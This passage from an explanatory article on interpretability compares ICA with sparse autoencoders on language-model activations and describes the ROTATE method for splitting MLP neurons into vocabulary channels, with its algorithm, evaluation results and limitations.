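Chance explains only the lowest similarities. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma's residual stream, the closest of 16,000 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.09. A similarity of 0.43 is well above that, but it still means the two directions are about 65 degrees apart, so most components have no close match.

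A component and an SAE feature can respond to the same text even when their directions are not very similar. The "after" component has a similarity of only 0.44 with its nearest SAE feature, but that feature was the most active SAE feature on the component's strongest example. In the examples with the lowest similarity, the nearest SAE feature was inactive.

The methods also seem to divide information differently. In a sentence about visiting a bank, GPT-2's SAE features mostly peaked at single tokens, while one ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Liu and Han therefore present ICA as a low-compute first look at a model, meant to complement SAEs rather than replace them.

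These tests cover only embeddings and the residual stream. Liu and Han did not fit ICA to the MLP activations, so their results do not compare ICA with the neurons most likely to form a privileged basis. The extensions they propose on their project page include MLP outputs, but those are also linear mixtures of the neurons' activations.

### Splitting neurons by their weights

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, another method that searches for heavy tails. It applies the search directly to MLP neurons and splits a neuron into several directions using only the model's weights.

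A neuron in a gated MLP has two weight vectors that read from the residual stream and one that writes to it. The unembedding matrix turns a residual stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so multiplying any of these weight vectors by it shows which tokens the vector is most aligned with. A vector strongly aligned with only a few tokens gives scores with high kurtosis. ICA measures kurtosis across many inputs, while ROTATE measures it across the vocabulary, so ROTATE needs no text.

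Avrahamy and colleagues first checked whether this kurtosis is related to meaning. Earlier researchers had identified neurons in two language models that each promote a single concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B. In another OLMo model, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early on. Kurtosis therefore distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, which automated explanation scores can fail to do.

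For a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a nearby direction with high kurtosis:

1. Start with a random reflection of w, which gives a new vector v of the same length.
2. Adjust the reflection to minimise −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w). The first term favours heavy tails, the last two keep v close to w, and λ sets the balance.
3. Save v as a "vocabulary channel", and exclude the tokens with the most extreme scores from later searches.
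4. Repeat 50 times.

Without step 3, nearly every search found the same channel. For the neuron that responds to 0.6 times "plural" plus 0.8 times "French", the ideal result would be two channels, one for each feature. If the features are perpendicular, the "plural" channel lies about 53 degrees from the neuron's own vector and the "French" channel about 37 degrees from it.

For example, one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 has positive activations on code and technical text about negative quantities, and negative activations on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE found separate channels for "negative, positive" and for "until" in the weights that read from the residual stream. Someone who looked only at the neuron's highest activations would have missed the "until" phrases.

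The researchers tested 100 neurons in each of four layers. For "faithfulness", a language model wrote sentences that matched a channel's description, and the researchers checked whether they activated the neuron significantly more than neutral sentences did. For "completeness", a language model saw text that strongly activated the neuron and chose the best of five descriptions. One described the neuron's channel most aligned with the text, and the other four came from different neurons. The SAE scores are the better of two versions with different descriptions.

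| Layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | SAE | Chance | Completeness: ROTATE | SAE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did better than the SAEs in every layer, but the SAEs were at a disadvantage. For each neuron, the researchers used 50 channels from ROTATE but only the 15 most aligned features from public SAEs trained on the residual stream. Having more channels makes it easier to find one that fits a particular text, which could raise ROTATE's completeness score.

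Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from a neuron's input weights. Removing the channel most aligned with a text reduced the neuron's activation on that text almost to zero, while removing other channels left it nearly unchanged. The way the channel was chosen explains some of this difference, since the channel most aligned with a text is likely to contribute much of the activation. The completeness scores show that the channels' descriptions often match the text too, but they did not match 40–45% of it in three of the four layers and 51% in the other.

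FastICA scored about the same as chance when the researchers used it as a baseline, with 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.18 for completeness. These scores have little bearing on Liu and Han's results because FastICA's input was the embeddings of the tokens most and least similar to one neuron's weights, rather than a large sample of the network's activations.

ROTATE and ICA also differ in purpose. ICA produces one set of axes for a whole layer, and a theorem guarantees that those axes are unique under the right conditions. ROTATE keeps the neuron as the unit of computation and looks for several meanings inside it. Its channels need not be independent or form a basis, so a layer can have more channels than dimensions. No comparable theorem guarantees that repeated runs of ROTATE will find similar channels, though they did in a test on 50 neurons, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

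By design, ROTATE finds only meanings that correspond to words or pieces of words. Other researchers have found neurons that track a token's position or adjust the model's confidence, and Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss such functions.
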